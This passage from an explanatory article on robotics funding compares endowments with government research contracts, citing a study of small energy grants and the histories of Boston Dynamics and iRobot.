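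An endowment, invested money that the owner can't take back, would have protected the institute better. But at a 4% annual return after inflation, $400 million would provide only $16 million a year, about a sixth of what the institute seems to have spent each year. Paying $100 million a year indefinitely would take $2.5 billion, and few corporations would give that much to researchers they could never redirect.

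### Government research contracts

Government contracts, which supported Boston Dynamics for two decades, pay for research without giving the funder shares, votes or a right to sell the company. Under American law the company usually keeps its patents, while the government gets a licence to use the inventions.

Small grants can also help a company find private investors. In a 2017 study, the economist Sabrina Howell compared small companies that narrowly won US Energy Department grants with those that narrowly missed. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while the much larger second grants had little effect. The winners probably used the first grant to build a prototype that eased investors' doubts. These were energy companies, but a robot maker with an untested gripper has a similar problem.

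The government's purpose still shapes the work, as it did with Boston Dynamics' robotic pack animals. Government contracts also bring paperwork, and military ones can restrict whom the company may sell to or raise money from. A budget dispute can interrupt them through no fault of the company. Congress let the main American programme of research grants for small companies lapse at the end of September 2025.

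iRobot probably came closest to using these contracts for both aims. Government money helped pay for PackBot, a tracked robot that soldiers used to inspect bombs, while the company developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner for ordinary homes. The two businesses gave it income from customers with very different budgets and needs. After iRobot listed in 2005, its shareholders could compare them. The vacuum cleaners grew much faster, an activist investor pressed the company to concentrate on them, and in 2016 iRobot sold its defence business for up to $45 million. That left it dependent on a product that Chinese competitors were learning to make more cheaply, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.
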